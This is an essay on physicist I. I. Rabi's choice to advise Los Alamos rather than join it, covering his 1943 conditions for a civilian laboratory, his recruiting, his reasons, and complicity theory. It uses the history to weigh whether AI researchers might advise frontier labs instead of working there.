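# Isidor Rabi's part-time role at Los Alamos as a model for AI researchers

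## What Rabi declined and what he did instead

In early 1943, the American physicist Isidor Isaac Rabi (1898–1988) turned down a senior full-time post at Los Alamos, the secret laboratory in New Mexico that designed the first atomic bombs. He instead advised its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, as an outside consultant until the bomb was ready. Scientists who fear what a technology could do can advise the people working on it, as Rabi did, or they can join the work, refuse any part in it, or join and later leave.

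Some AI researchers now face a similar choice about frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Jobs there often involve capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more rather than to make them safer. A researcher who thinks this work is dangerous might still advise such a company without joining its staff, as Rabi advised Los Alamos. Whether the comparison is sound depends first on what Rabi did, and letters from 1942 and 1943 record much of it.

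### Two laboratories

Rabi was a professor at Columbia University in New York. In the 1930s he had found a way to measure the magnetic properties of atomic nuclei very precisely, which won him the 1944 Nobel Prize in Physics. Late in 1940 he took leave to work at the MIT Radiation Laboratory (the Rad Lab) in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which developed radar. He was its associate director, under Lee DuBridge.

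Oppenheimer, a theoretical physicist at Berkeley, had been Rabi's friend since they met in Germany in 1929. By late 1942 he was organizing the new laboratory at Los Alamos for the Manhattan Project, the American program to build an atomic bomb. Brigadier General Leslie Groves of the Army Corps of Engineers ran the project and could supply land, buildings and money. Oppenheimer had to recruit the physicists, and many of those he wanted were already working on radar.

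### The offer

In *Robert Oppenheimer*, a collection of Oppenheimer's letters with commentary, Smith and Weiner (1980) describe his visit to Cambridge in mid-December 1942 as a "personal raid on the Rad Lab." He talked at length with the theorist Hans Bethe and his wife Rose about pay and living conditions in New Mexico, and on December 22 Bethe sent Oppenheimer a list of questions. Bethe had also been trying to recruit Norman Ramsey and Rabi, two physicists on leave from Columbia. Ramsey would come if Rabi did, and the editors describe Rabi as "wavering but not yet convinced."

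Rabi had declined to join the project by February 26, 1943, roughly two months after Oppenheimer's trip to Cambridge, though the letters in this exchange don't include the exact date. On February 1, Oppenheimer was still writing about the risk that he would "fail to have the men from M.I.T. with us," a group that included Rabi. On February 26, he wrote to Rabi that he knew Rabi had "good personal reasons for not wanting to join the project," and that he was not asking him to.

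Oppenheimer's letter of February 26 names no title, and later accounts disagree about the post. Late in life, Rabi told the journalist Bill Moyers in the television interview *I. I. Rabi* that Oppenheimer had wanted him as "the associate director." The National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists* gives the same title and places the job at Los Alamos. The Nuclear Museum writes in its profile of Rabi that he rejected an offer to become deputy director of the whole Manhattan Project. This is probably a mistake, because Oppenheimer directed one laboratory and reported to Groves, so he could not have offered the second-highest position in the project.

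### Four conditions

The Army planned to make Los Alamos a military laboratory, with its scientists in uniform. Oppenheimer was willing to become an officer, but according to Smith and Weiner, he was "a minority of one" on this among the advisers and colleagues he had recruited.

On Saturday, January 30, 1943, Oppenheimer met four physicists at the Biltmore Hotel in New York: Rabi, Luis Alvarez and Robert Bacher from the Rad Lab, and Edwin McMillan from Berkeley. In *"Military laboratory" evolves into academic outpost*, an article on the laboratory's history, Bacher recalls asking who would have the last word at Los Alamos. He says Oppenheimer was slow to tell them, and when the answer came "we were horrified." Bacher was recalling this long afterward, but Oppenheimer's own account, written two days after the meeting, agrees on the substance.

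That account is a letter to James Conant, who chaired the National Defense Research Committee, a civilian body that organized wartime science. In it, Oppenheimer lists four "indispensable conditions for the success of the project" and says that Rabi formulated them with the full agreement of the other three men.

1. The laboratory must be civilian. A staff divided between soldiers and civilians would quarrel, and morale would collapse. Worse, scientists under military command would have to follow their superiors' instructions on any question, so the laboratory would lose its scientific autonomy. Oppenheimer had tried to persuade the others that this would not happen, and failed.
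2. The military could carry out security measures, but the laboratory must decide which measures to apply. Oppenheimer fully agreed with this one.
3. The laboratory must be able to buy equipment through the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the civilian agency to which Conant's committee belonged, as well as through the Army.
4. The laboratory must have high priority for the few people it urgently needed. Oppenheimer named two: Dana Mitchell of Columbia, to run procurement, and Alexander Allen, to organize the laboratory's practical side.

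These conditions were about how to run the laboratory, and Rabi presented them as things the project needed to succeed. None concerned whether to build the bomb or what the government might do with it.

The four conditions mattered because the physicists could refuse to come. Oppenheimer told Conant that he might have been able to get a laboratory going without them, "with some sacrifice and considerable delay," but he now thought "the solidarity of physicists" made this unworkable. He expected that if the Army refused, he would lose the MIT group, and others who had planned to come would reconsider or arrive with misgivings that made them less useful. Vannevar Bush, the head of the OSRD, told Oppenheimer that he agreed with all four conditions. Bush would not overrule Groves, who had the authority to settle them, but he also declined to ask any employer to release scientists for Los Alamos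 until someone settled them.

Oppenheimer then left part of the argument to Rabi. He wrote that Rabi would be in Washington that week and that he had suggested Rabi discuss these matters with Conant. Oppenheimer was returning to Berkeley.

### The compromise of February 25

The *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer* (1943) divided the laboratory's work into two periods. During the first, which covered experimental studies in science, engineering and ordnance, Los Alamos would be "on a strictly civilian basis," under a contract between the War Department and the University of California. The second would begin with large-scale experiments on dangerous material, no earlier than January 1, 1944. From then on the scientific and engineering staff would be commissioned officers, but nobody who had worked there as a civilian would have to accept a commission.

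This gave Rabi about half of his first condition, and he did better on the others. The letter made Oppenheimer responsible for secrecy among the civilian staff and had the Army's guards maintain whatever precautions Oppenheimer thought necessary, which came close to meeting the second condition. Procurement would run under the university contract, on terms much like those of the OSRD. Of the two men named in the fourth condition, Mitchell came and ran procurement, but Allen did not come.

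Groves and Conant allowed Oppenheimer to show the letter to scientists he was trying to hire, and he had a copy sent to Rabi at once.

The date passed and the scientists stayed civilians, so the second period never began in the form they had described. Bacher, who sat on the laboratory's governing board, believed that Groves never raised the question again, and Smith and Weiner report that the official historians of the Atomic Energy Commission found no evidence that he did. In an interview about forty years later, published by the Nuclear Museum, Bacher credited Groves's good sense as a manager, saying Groves had come to see that a military laboratory would not work. Bacher was guessing at Groves's thinking, but the record does show that Los Alamos remained civilian to the end of the war, and that Rabi drew up the demand for this shortly before he declined to work there.

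### The two requests

On February 26, the day after the compromise, Oppenheimer wrote to Rabi. He said his "strong and extremely painful attempt" in Washington to have the project moved to the OSRD had failed. He was not sure the new arrangement would work, but he was willing to try it. He mentioned in passing that he and Rabi saw the project differently. Then he asked Rabi for two things, "within the limits set by your own conscience."

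One of Oppenheimer's requests was that Rabi attend a planning conference at Los Alamos in April. He promised that this was not a trick to draw Rabi into the project and that they would not talk politics. He said the meeting was "just for the physics" and any simple arrangements needed to get the physics done.

Oppenheimer's other request was for help with recruiting. He wrote that he would be "more than reluctant" to do without Bethe and Bacher. Rabi had a great deal of influence with both men, who had influence with many others, and Oppenheimer asked him to use it "to persuade them to come rather than to stay away." Rabi had known Bethe since they were both in Munich in the late 1920s and had worked with Bacher at Columbia in the 1930s, and all three were now at the Rad Lab. Oppenheimer sent copies of the letter to Conant and Groves, so both knew he was asking for this help from a man who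 would not join.

This was a lot to ask, because Bethe and Bacher were senior physicists. If Rabi persuaded them to join, the laboratory would gain two full-time leaders in place of Rabi, who had declined.

### April 1943

Rabi went to the conference. Testifying at the 1954 government hearing on Oppenheimer's security clearance, he dated his first contact with Los Alamos to "about April 15, 1943" and said Oppenheimer had called a group together to discuss "the policy and technical direction of the laboratory" (reprinted in Polenberg, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, 2002). Oppenheimer had written to the physicist Enrico Fermi on March 11 that the conference would discuss the laboratory's scientific problems and define its schedules and detailed experimental program. Both descriptions sound broader than the one in the invitation.

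The meeting began with lectures by Robert Serber, a theorist who had been Oppenheimer's student, because most of those present knew only parts of the project. Serber covered how much energy a bomb would release, how much material it would need, how to bring that material together fast enough, and what damage it would do. He also covered the "super," a far more powerful weapon that would burn deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Rabi was present when the participants then planned the work of the laboratory's four divisions: theoretical physics, experimental physics, chemistry and metallurgy, and ordnance.

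Bacher remembered himself and Rabi as probably the only people there who did not belong to the project. He may have been defining outsiders narrowly. Smith and Weiner say that other consultants attended, as did a reviewing committee that Groves had appointed, and Fermi was still based in Chicago. But Bacher's own position was undecided, since he had helped considerably with the planning and still had a job in Cambridge.

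In a memorandum of April 28, Oppenheimer offered Bacher the direction of all experimental physics at Los Alamos and a seat on the governing board. He told Bacher to accept "without further delay" even though he could not leave MIT before the middle of June. He wrote that he had discussed the points in Bacher's recent letter with seven people, including Rabi. In the meantime there were more staff to recruit. Much of that work had to happen soon and could not be done in New Mexico, and Oppenheimer hoped "that you and Rabi together will get to work on it." He had asked Rabi two months earlier to help bring in two named men, and was now counting on him as a general recruiter for the laboratory.

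### Bethe and Bacher

Both men came, Bethe as head of the Theoretical Division and Bacher to run experimental physics. Bacher was still so opposed to Army control that his letter of acceptance also served as his resignation, effective the day the Army took over. Decades later, in the Nuclear Museum interview, the historian Martin Sherwin suggested that Bacher had threatened to leave if anyone put him in uniform. Bacher corrected him, saying the letter "was my resignation from the project on the day it became a military project." The Army never took over, so the resignation never took effect. The Caltech Archives' *Robert F. Bacher Oral History Interview* dates his arrival to June 1943, and he stayed through the war as one of Oppenheimer's most trusted associates.

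It is hard to say how much of this was Rabi's doing. He may have had little influence on Bethe's decision. The Bethes had been asking since December about details such as the stoves in the houses, Rose Bethe had offered to run an employment agency for the town, and Bethe was recruiting for Oppenheimer before Oppenheimer asked Rabi to recruit him. Rabi's persuasion could have mattered more with Bacher, who hesitated until the end of April, but the surviving memorandum shows that Oppenheimer did the persuading himself after consulting Rabi. Rabi's clearest contribution to both decisions was probably the fight over the military laboratory. According to *Establishing Los Alamos*, an OSTI history from the US Department of Energy, the issue came to a head when Oppenheimer tried to recruit Bacher and Rabi, and Groves and Conant wrote their letter at Oppenheimer's request.

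In December, Ramsey was willing to come to Los Alamos only if Rabi did, but he went anyway in 1943 and stayed until 1945 as a consultant to the Secretary of War.

### The terms of the consulting

For the rest of the war Rabi kept his post at the Rad Lab and traveled to Los Alamos when Oppenheimer needed him. Nobody seems to have published a count of his visits. Moyers says he went "frequently" and calls him a troubleshooter for Oppenheimer. The National Park Service says he visited "often," and the Nuclear Museum describes "occasional trips." Lamperti (2012), in *Thoughts on Making the Bomb*, an essay that admires Rabi's decision, says only that he did "some consulting" while keeping up his radar work. All four descriptions could fit several visits a year, or many more or fewer. The two visits with firm dates are the conference of April 1943 and the bomb test of July 1945. Neither the Park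 Service nor the museum mentions whether the project paid him.

Rabi's freedom to come and go was unusual. The Army fenced and guarded the whole town, and the laboratory stood behind a second fence inside it. Groves wanted people in the Manhattan Project to know as little as possible beyond their own jobs, but Rabi heard about the laboratory's work as a whole and then went back to Massachusetts. Atomic Archive's *I.I. Rabi (1898–1988)* says that he "reluctantly agreed" to serve as a visiting consultant and calls him one of very few exceptions to the strict security rules. Fermi also visited and advised from Chicago before he moved to Los Alamos, and the National Park Service lists the physicists Ernest Lawrence and Niels Bohr as visiting consultants.

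Rabi had access to more than the bomb the laboratory was trying to finish. In 1954 he testified that the super had been "under intense study" from his first contact with Los Alamos and was discussed throughout the war. He could describe how the problem had looked to the people working on it: "The more one looked at it, the tougher it looked."

Rabi was also present on July 16, 1945, when the laboratory exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert, in a test Oppenheimer had named Trinity. Rabi had led the physicists' objections when Groves wanted to put them in uniform, but according to the Atomic Archive biography, Groves made a special effort to bring him out for the days before the test so that he could help steady Oppenheimer.

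Rabi watched from what he remembered as about ten miles away. He told Moyers that during the countdown he asked the man behind him, who had worked at the laboratory, whether he was excited. The man said no. Rabi asked him again after the flash and the fireball, and this time he said yes.

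## Why Rabi declined

The best-known explanation for Rabi's decision is that he did not want "the culmination of three centuries of physics" to be a weapon of mass destruction. Only the quoted phrase dates from 1943, and it survives because Oppenheimer repeated it to Rabi to disagree with it. Most of the other evidence about Rabi's reasons comes from interviews he gave late in life, long after he knew how the war and the bomb had turned out.

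### The remark about three centuries

In a letter to Rabi of February 26, 1943, which Smith and Weiner print from a carbon copy, Oppenheimer described his failed attempt to move the project to the OSRD. He then wrote that he would take a different stand if he believed with Rabi that the project was "the culmination of three centuries of physics." He put the words in quotation marks, so Rabi had presumably said or written them to him not long before. No letter or talk in which Rabi uses them seems to have turned up.

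The longer version comes from *American Prometheus*, Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin's 2005 biography of Oppenheimer. In their account, Rabi told Oppenheimer that he didn't want a weapon of mass destruction to be "the culmination of three centuries of physics." Only the words in quotation marks come from Oppenheimer's letter, which they cite from Smith and Weiner's edition. The part about a weapon of mass destruction is therefore probably the biographers' interpretation of what Rabi meant. It is a reasonable guess, but later writers have turned it into a quotation. The summary of one academic profile of Rabi presents the whole sentence as his own words and changes "three centuries" to "three hundred years."

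In Christopher Nolan's 2023 film *Oppenheimer*, adapted from the biography, Rabi says the longer version to Oppenheimer in person. He says it after a line about bombs falling on the just and the unjust, which the real Rabi said decades after the war.

It is unclear from the words Oppenheimer quoted what Rabi objected to, and they don't mention a weapon. Three centuries is roughly the time since Galileo, so Rabi was giving the project an enormous place in the history of science. He may have meant that physicists should not let the Army run something so important. That would fit the paragraph in which Oppenheimer quotes him, which is about who should control the project, and the conditions Rabi had drawn up a month earlier.

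It would also fit how he behaved at the Rad Lab. Rabi told Moyers that a visitor from Washington once brought specifications for some "black boxes" and would not say what they were for. When the military came back months later, Rabi told them to bring people who understood aircraft, radio and tactics, and talk about it. He did not want the military to use physicists merely "as technicians."

But Oppenheimer's next sentences are about weapons and the Nazis, so he probably thought Rabi objected to the bomb itself. Rabi could easily have held both views.

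### Oppenheimer's reply

Oppenheimer answered that to him the project was "primarily the development in time of war of a military weapon of some consequence." A physicist who sees the bomb as what physics has been leading up to for three hundred years has to ask whether this is what physics should be for. Oppenheimer saw it as a weapon for use in a war, so he could ask the more ordinary question of whether the war made it necessary, and he thought it did because the Nazis left no choice.

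In the surviving copy, he writes the opposite, that the Nazis did not "allow us the option of carrying out that development." Smith and Weiner note that the argument seems to need "not" before "carrying out," and that they have not located the original. The omission is almost certainly a slip, because the literal sentence would mean that the Nazis were preventing the Allies from building the bomb, which makes no sense from someone explaining why he will go on building it.

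According to *Rabi, Isidor Isaac*, a biographical dictionary entry, Rabi had worried since the discovery of nuclear fission in 1939 that German physicists, whom he greatly respected, might find a military use for it. But even if Oppenheimer was right that the Allies had to build the bomb, Rabi didn't necessarily have to help run the laboratory, and Oppenheimer did not claim that he did. Oppenheimer wrote that Rabi had "good personal reasons" for staying out, and added, "Like Toscanini's violinist, you do not like music." This is apparently a joke about a player in the conductor Arturo Toscanini's orchestra, and it suggests that Oppenheimer thought Rabi found the work distasteful, whether or not he considered it necessary.

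### Radar and the odds of success

The reason Rabi stressed most was radar. He told Moyers that he had thought over Oppenheimer's offer and turned it down, saying, "I'm very serious about this war. We could lose it with insufficient radar." Richard Rhodes's 1986 history, *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, contains nearly the same words. When Moyers raised the view that the Allies might have won without the bomb but would have lost without radar, Rabi replied, "That's exactly it."

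When Moyers asked why radar was more urgent, Rabi cited the V-bombs that Germany launched at England, which radar helped gunners shoot down. He can't have had these in mind when he declined, since the attacks began in June 1944. The submarine war in the Atlantic fits the date better. In early 1943, German U-boats were sinking many Allied ships, and radar was already helping to find the U-boats.

*Rabi, Isidor Isaac* gives the related reason that Rabi doubted the bomb would be ready in time to affect the outcome of the war. By 1943 he was dealing with officials in Washington on policy, and he knew that radar was already affecting the fighting. Many of his colleagues shared these doubts. Lamperti quotes Bacher as saying that people at the Rad Lab thought it was crazy to take physicists off radar and put them on "this fool's project out there." The doubts were correct about Germany, which surrendered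 two months before Los Alamos tested its first bomb in July 1945.

Radar may not fully explain why Rabi declined, because he was also helping Oppenheimer recruit. Lamperti argues that moving physicists from the Rad Lab to Los Alamos must have lengthened the war against Germany to some extent, and credits Rabi with seeing that radar mattered more. But Lamperti doesn't mention that Oppenheimer had asked Rabi to persuade Bethe and Bacher to leave the Rad Lab. If Rabi thought radar needed every good physicist it had, it is hard to see why he would have helped with this. He may have thought the Rad Lab could spare two physicists but not him, its associate director, or he may have had other reasons for declining.

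### Family and independence

One of those reasons was his family. Lamperti reports that Rabi's wife, Helen, did not want to go to Los Alamos, and that the couple thought the move would be bad for their children. They had two daughters, aged about thirteen and eight. The "good personal reasons" in Oppenheimer's letter could easily refer to this. However, Lamperti was writing in 2012 and seems to rely on John Rigden's 1987 biography, *Rabi*.

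Rigden also quotes Rabi on why he stayed off the payroll. "I refused to," Rabi said. "I wanted to have my lines of communication clear." He added that he sat on none of the laboratory's important committees and was just Oppenheimer's adviser. He was explaining his terms as an adviser, not why he turned down the associate directorship, but the two decisions were probably connected. As an unpaid outsider, he could tell Oppenheimer what he thought without being anybody's subordinate. Someone with no moral objection to the bomb could have wanted that independence too.

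### Shanghai, Germany and Hiroshima

Rigden's biography also quotes Rabi's clearest statement of a moral reason for declining. Rabi said he had been "strongly opposed to bombing" ever since he saw pictures of a Japanese air attack on the outskirts of Shanghai. A bomb, he said, "falls on the just and the unjust." He thought atomic bombs took the same principle a step further, and added, "I didn't like it then." By "then" he meant during the war, so his objection predated Hiroshima.

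Rabi was vague about the year he saw the pictures. He told Moyers that he had seen the film in "1932 or so," and Japanese aircraft bombed the Chapei district of Shanghai in January 1932. Bird and Sherwin give the year as 1931 and Lamperti as 1933, though they quote the same page of Rigden.

More importantly, Rabi drew a different lesson from the pictures when he talked to Moyers. He said that seeing people flee the bombardment "finished me with Japan," and that the Japanese were "at war with civilization." He was explaining why he was willing to fight Japan, whereas in Rigden's book the memory explains why he opposed bombing. He may well have felt both things in 1932, but the interview makes the memory weaker evidence of a settled objection to bombs.

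Rabi was much less troubled by the bombing of Germany. He acknowledged that the Rad Lab had helped develop bombing devices and that its radar contributed to the bombing of German cities. "I didn't mind so much bombing Germans because they were Nazis," he said, which Lamperti quotes as a sign that his opposition was inconsistent. A more charitable interpretation is that he hated bombing but thought some enemies were bad enough to justify it. He told Moyers that he considered the Nazis his "personal enemies." Either way, his objection to bombing becomes a weaker explanation for his decision. In early 1943, most of the physicists joining Los Alamos thought of the bomb as a weapon against Germany, or as protection against a German one. If Rabi could accept radar that guided bombers to German cities, he could probably have accepted a bomb built for that war.

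Rabi also accepted the use of the bomb on Japan. When Moyers asked whether he had approved of President Truman's decision to bomb Hiroshima, he answered, "Oh, yes." His main argument was that Europe was starving, only the United States could feed it, and the Pacific offensive was using up American shipping. He also said the Americans had expected a million casualties and mentioned the mood of the American public, but added that he wasn't justifying the bombing on military grounds. According to Lamperti, Rabi knew that Japan had been defeated without the atomic bombs, and accepted them because they helped to end the war quickly.

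Moyers asked why the United States could not have demonstrated the bomb in an uninhabited place. Rabi thought this would not have shown much. It would have taken time, it was unclear whom the Japanese would have sent to watch, and the Americans would have had to convince them that what they saw was really a bomb.

Even so, he found the destruction horrifying. According to one report, 1,800 of Hiroshima's 2,400 nurses, orderlies and first aid workers became casualties in an instant, and Rabi had once said that this struck him more than the 100,000 dead. He told Moyers that it meant the destruction of a society, and that American leaders did not understand how vulnerable their own society was. He worried about the next war, but did not say that the 1945 decision to use the bomb had been wrong.

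### How much his conscience mattered

Oppenheimer's letter is the best evidence that Rabi had moral reasons, because Oppenheimer knew him well and wrote it within weeks of the refusal. He asked for Rabi's help "within the limits set by your own conscience," so he evidently thought Rabi had scruples that might stop him even from advising. He did not say what they were. They could have been about the bomb, or about working for the Army, which Bacher disliked enough to resign in advance.

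Rabi's later actions make it unlikely that he thought building the bomb was wrong. On February 10, 1943, he sent Oppenheimer suggestions for organizing the laboratory, and he later advised it and helped it recruit. According to *Rabi, Isidor Isaac*, he and Niels Bohr became senior consultants to Oppenheimer in the summer of 1944. Even his objection to uniforms was partly that they would get in the way of building the bomb. He told Sherwin in 1982 that Oppenheimer seriously wanted to win the war, "but we couldn't make a bomb that way."

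Rabi came closest to explaining why he declined when he told Moyers, "I wasn't opposed to the project — my own participation." The sentence is incomplete, and Moyers returned to the subject of radar before Rabi could say more. Rabi most likely meant that he objected only to taking part himself, but he then agreed that radar was more urgent and did not mention a moral objection.

Rabi didn't describe the bomb as a disgrace to physics. In his 1954 testimony, part of which is in Atomic Archive's *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, he called it "a tremendous achievement." He was defending Oppenheimer, so he had a reason to praise the laboratory's work. But he was just as warm decades later with Moyers, when he called the project "a real, real adventure." He said he was sorry that Oppenheimer had quoted the line "Now I am become death, the destroyer of worlds," because Rabi didn't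 see it that way. At the Trinity test, he had first felt pleased by the success and then horrified.

Rabi's later regrets were mostly about what happened after the war. He gave a talk called "How Well We Meant" at a Los Alamos reunion, apparently in 1983. According to Time's *What the Physicist Saw*, he recalled why nuclear weapons had been necessary and lamented how they had expanded since. In a documentary with the same title, made for the laboratory's fortieth anniversary (Fabin, 1983), Rabi, Bethe and two other physicists discuss their dismay at the arms race and the moral responsibility of scientists. These regrets are consistent with Rabi's opposition to the hydrogen bomb in 1949, but they don't show that he thought the first bomb was a mistake.

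Accounts that present Rabi as a scientist who refused to work on the bomb tend to leave much of this out. The academic profile that misquotes him mentions in its summary that he turned down the post, but not that he advised the laboratory anyway. Lamperti is more careful, and reports both the consulting and Rabi's acceptance of Hiroshima. But he also pairs Rabi with Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left Los Alamos on moral grounds in late 1944, and leaves out Rabi's recruiting. The National Park Service simplifies in the other direction, giving Rabi's belief in radar as his reason for declining and omitting any scruples.

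Rabi helped build the bomb, which is strong evidence that he did not refuse on principle to do so. Radar was probably his main reason for declining the post. His statements about it are late, but they fit what he did for the rest of the war. He probably had moral misgivings too, since they appear both in Oppenheimer's letter and in what Rabi said decades later. It is much less clear how much they mattered compared with radar and his family's wishes, and nothing he said settles whether he would have gone to Los Alamos if radar had been less urgent.

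## Is advising morally different from joining?

Rabi's reasons for declining the Los Alamos post don't settle whether the role he took instead was a good one. A person could advise a weapons project out of conscience and still help it do great harm.

During the war, some physicists joined projects, while others advised, refused, or left. Joining means taking a place on a project's staff and working under its direction. Advising means helping with the work while keeping a job elsewhere. Refusing means not contributing in any role, and leaving means joining and then stopping before the work is over.

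### Four physicists

Robert Wilson joined Los Alamos in 1943, while still in his twenties, and later headed its Research Division. He had a Quaker, pacifist background, but he thought the Allies needed the bomb first to deter Germany from using one. Lamperti describes meetings Wilson organized about what the bomb would mean for civilization. Oppenheimer came and argued that the world had to learn how terrible the bomb was before it could find ways to control it, and Wilson let himself be persuaded. He kept working after Germany surrendered in May 1945. "I'd like to have stopped," he said years later. "I can't understand why I didn't."

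The Austrian physicist Lise Meitner refused to work at Los Alamos. She had fled Nazi Germany for Sweden in 1938, and that winter she and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that uranium nuclei could split. In 1943 the British invited her to join their group at Los Alamos. According to her biographer Ruth Sime, she answered that she would have nothing to do with a bomb. Her refusal had no visible effect on the project, and American newspapers still gave her a share of the credit after Hiroshima.

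Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left the project. He had begun studying the bomb in England in 1939 for the same reason as Wilson, and reached Los Alamos early in 1944. Rotblat recalls in *Rotblat Account* that General Groves said at dinner that March that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. When it became clear late in 1944 that Germany had given up its bomb project, Rotblat asked to go home. Security officers produced a dossier accusing him of spying. He showed that much of it was invented, but they still insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve, took up medical physics, and later helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met. He and the conferences shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

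Because of this secrecy, Rotblat's example could not influence his colleagues. Twenty-five years after the first bomb test, Wilson, who still didn't know that Rotblat had left, wrote that among hundreds of scientists "it might have been expected that at least one would have left." Rotblat later asked others why they had stayed. Most often they said they were curious whether the bomb would work. Some said the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, or that leaving could hurt their careers. Forty years on, Rotblat himself wrote that he could not guarantee he would act differently in a similar situation.

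As an adviser, Rabi knew as much about the project as a senior staff member, but he could go back to Massachusetts after each visit.

### Contribution and blame

The simplest argument for advising is that an adviser contributes less than a member of staff, and so bears less responsibility for the result. *On Complicity and Compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2013) offers a way to test this, defining complicity as contributing, at least potentially, to a wrong that somebody else commits. If the Allies did nothing wrong in building or using the bomb, nobody at Los Alamos was complicit. The argument about advisers therefore matters only to someone who thinks that at least part of the project was wrong, such as the bombing of cities.

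For Lepora and Goodin, how much blame an accomplice deserves depends on four things: how bad the wrong is, how responsible the accomplice is for helping, how much the help contributes, and how far the accomplice shares the wrongdoer's purpose. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online summary that applies the theory to technologists, turns this into a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

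A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint bears no responsibility or blame because the act was not voluntary, but someone who knowingly and freely helps with a plan they dislike still deserves some blame.

The responsibility factor, which covers whether a person acted freely and knew what they were contributing to, would do little to excuse Rabi. Nobody forced him to advise, and he had heard Robert Serber's lectures on the damage a bomb would do. Many full-time technicians knew far less. Lepora and Goodin also distinguish people who make a plan from people who only follow one. In their example, two scientists work on a nuclear bomb, one helping to form the plan and the other doing a technical job for pay. Both are complicit, but in very different roles. Rabi attended the conference that planned the laboratory's program, so in this respect he was closer to the planner than many people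 on the payroll were.

Rabi never joined the Los Alamos staff, but that is a weak defense against a charge of complicity. Lepora and Goodin hold that knowingly contributing to a wrong is enough for complicity, "without in any sense 'joining him' in committing it." Being called a consultant is no defense either. In the online summary, consultants who install a tracking database for an oppressive regime count as full partners in the wrong.

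The remaining difference is the size of the contribution, where an adviser seems to have the best case, but hours worked can be a poor measure of it. In an invented example, a physicist advises a weapons laboratory for two years, using 5% of their working time, and also urges two people to come as full-time division heads for two years each. The advice adds up to 0.1 years of full-time work. If the adviser's urging raises each person's chance of coming from 60% to 85%, the laboratory gains an average of one year of a division head's work (4 × 0.25), and the adviser contributes 1.1 years in total. A colleague who joins full time for the same two years and recruits nobody contributes 2 years, so the adviser contributes 55% as much in 5% of the time.

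The result depends heavily on how persuasive the adviser is:

| Increase in each recruit's chance of coming | Adviser's expected contribution | Compared with a full-time colleague |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 years | 5% |
| 10 percentage points | 0.5 years | 25% |
| 25 percentage points | 1.1 years | 55% |
| 47.5 percentage points | 2.0 years | 100% |

These figures weight everyone's work equally and leave out whoever might have filled the posts instead. It is unclear which row fits Rabi, since Bethe probably needed little persuading and Bacher may have needed more.

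A defender of advising can reply that the division heads made their own decisions. Lepora and Goodin accept that a person's responsibility shrinks when other people's choices come between the act and the wrong, but they don't say by how much. If the recruits' work counts at half weight, the adviser in the example contributes 0.6 years, or 30% of what the full-time colleague does. That is still six times the figure based on hours alone.

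A better reply is that the adviser could have both joined and recruited. That would have contributed 3 years, compared with 1.1 for advising and recruiting. So the same person usually contributes less as an adviser, but an influential adviser can easily contribute more than an ordinary member of staff.

Lepora and Goodin also think complicity is sometimes justified. A review of *On Complicity and Compromise* in the journal *Ethics & International Affairs* gives the example of Oskar Schindler, who contributed to the Nazi war effort while saving more than 1,700 Jews. The reviewer warns that some readers will find this approach too consequentialist. Still, the approach suggests that advisers should focus less on showing that they contributed little and more on showing what good their contribution did.

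### Freedom to object

An adviser with a secure job elsewhere might do good by telling the people in charge that they are wrong, which an employee can't do without risking a salary. Rabi's clearest chance to do this came in 1949, when he sat on the General Advisory Committee, outside experts who advised the Atomic Energy Commission. The Soviet Union had just tested its first atomic bomb, and the commission asked the committee whether the United States should make an all-out effort to build the super, or hydrogen bomb.

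Oppenheimer chaired the General Advisory Committee's meeting on October 29 and 30, 1949. The eight members present thought an "imaginative and concerted attack on the problem" had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. They expected it to be hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs. None of them would endorse developing it as a high priority, and six, including Oppenheimer, Conant and DuBridge, signed a statement that "a super bomb should never be produced." At his 1954 hearing, part of which appears in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer confirmed that this meant opposing the program itself, not only a crash program.

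Rabi and Enrico Fermi wrote a separate statement in stronger moral language. They called the super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the president to tell the public that it was wrong "on fundamental ethical principles" to start developing it. But their policy was probably less absolute than the other six's. The other six wanted an unqualified American commitment not to build the weapon, while Rabi and Fermi wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge. They thought the United States could detect another country's test without inspectors, and could retaliate with ordinary atomic bombs if an enemy used a super.

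Supporters of the weapon thought this reasoning was confused. One critic, in a document the U.S. State Department later published, asked why anyone should object to the super in particular if it could do no more than the bombs America already had. President Truman rejected the committee's advice in January 1950, and the United States tested its first hydrogen device in 1952.

The episode shows that advisers could object forcefully to a weapon, and Rabi did not lose his position for it. He succeeded Oppenheimer as the committee's chairman in 1952. But the committee's advice was secret, so its members could not take their case to the public themselves. The government could also stop consulting them. When Rabi defended Oppenheimer in 1954, in testimony that Lamperti quotes, he told the hearing, "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him." Rabi meant that the government didn't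 need to humiliate Oppenheimer with a hearing, but his remark also illustrates how little protection an adviser has.

Confidential advice can help a project the adviser opposes. In their 1974 book *Advice and Dissent*, the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel describe how officials misrepresented such advice about two missile defense systems, Sentinel and Safeguard. An adviser in this position lends the project credibility and can't easily correct the record.

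The historian Benjamin Wilson questions whether such advisers were independent at all. His book *Strange Stability* (2025) is about the scientists who advised the American government on nuclear weapons during the Cold War and had a reputation for restraining it. He told the Harvard Gazette, in *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), that they represented powerful institutions, "including extremely successful weapons contractors," and always argued for more research to make better weapons. Many academic physicists also more than doubled their salaries by consulting on projects after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, according to Palladium's *When Elite Physicists Advised Washington* (2022).

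Benjamin Wilson's best-known examples are Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, who published an article against missile defense in *Scientific American* in 1968. *Strange Stability: Learning from Scientific Myths of the Nuclear Age*, a 2026 essay about Wilson's book, recounts his claims that their first draft supported missile defense, that the magazine's editors pushed them to oppose it, and that both men had contracts with weapons makers at the time.

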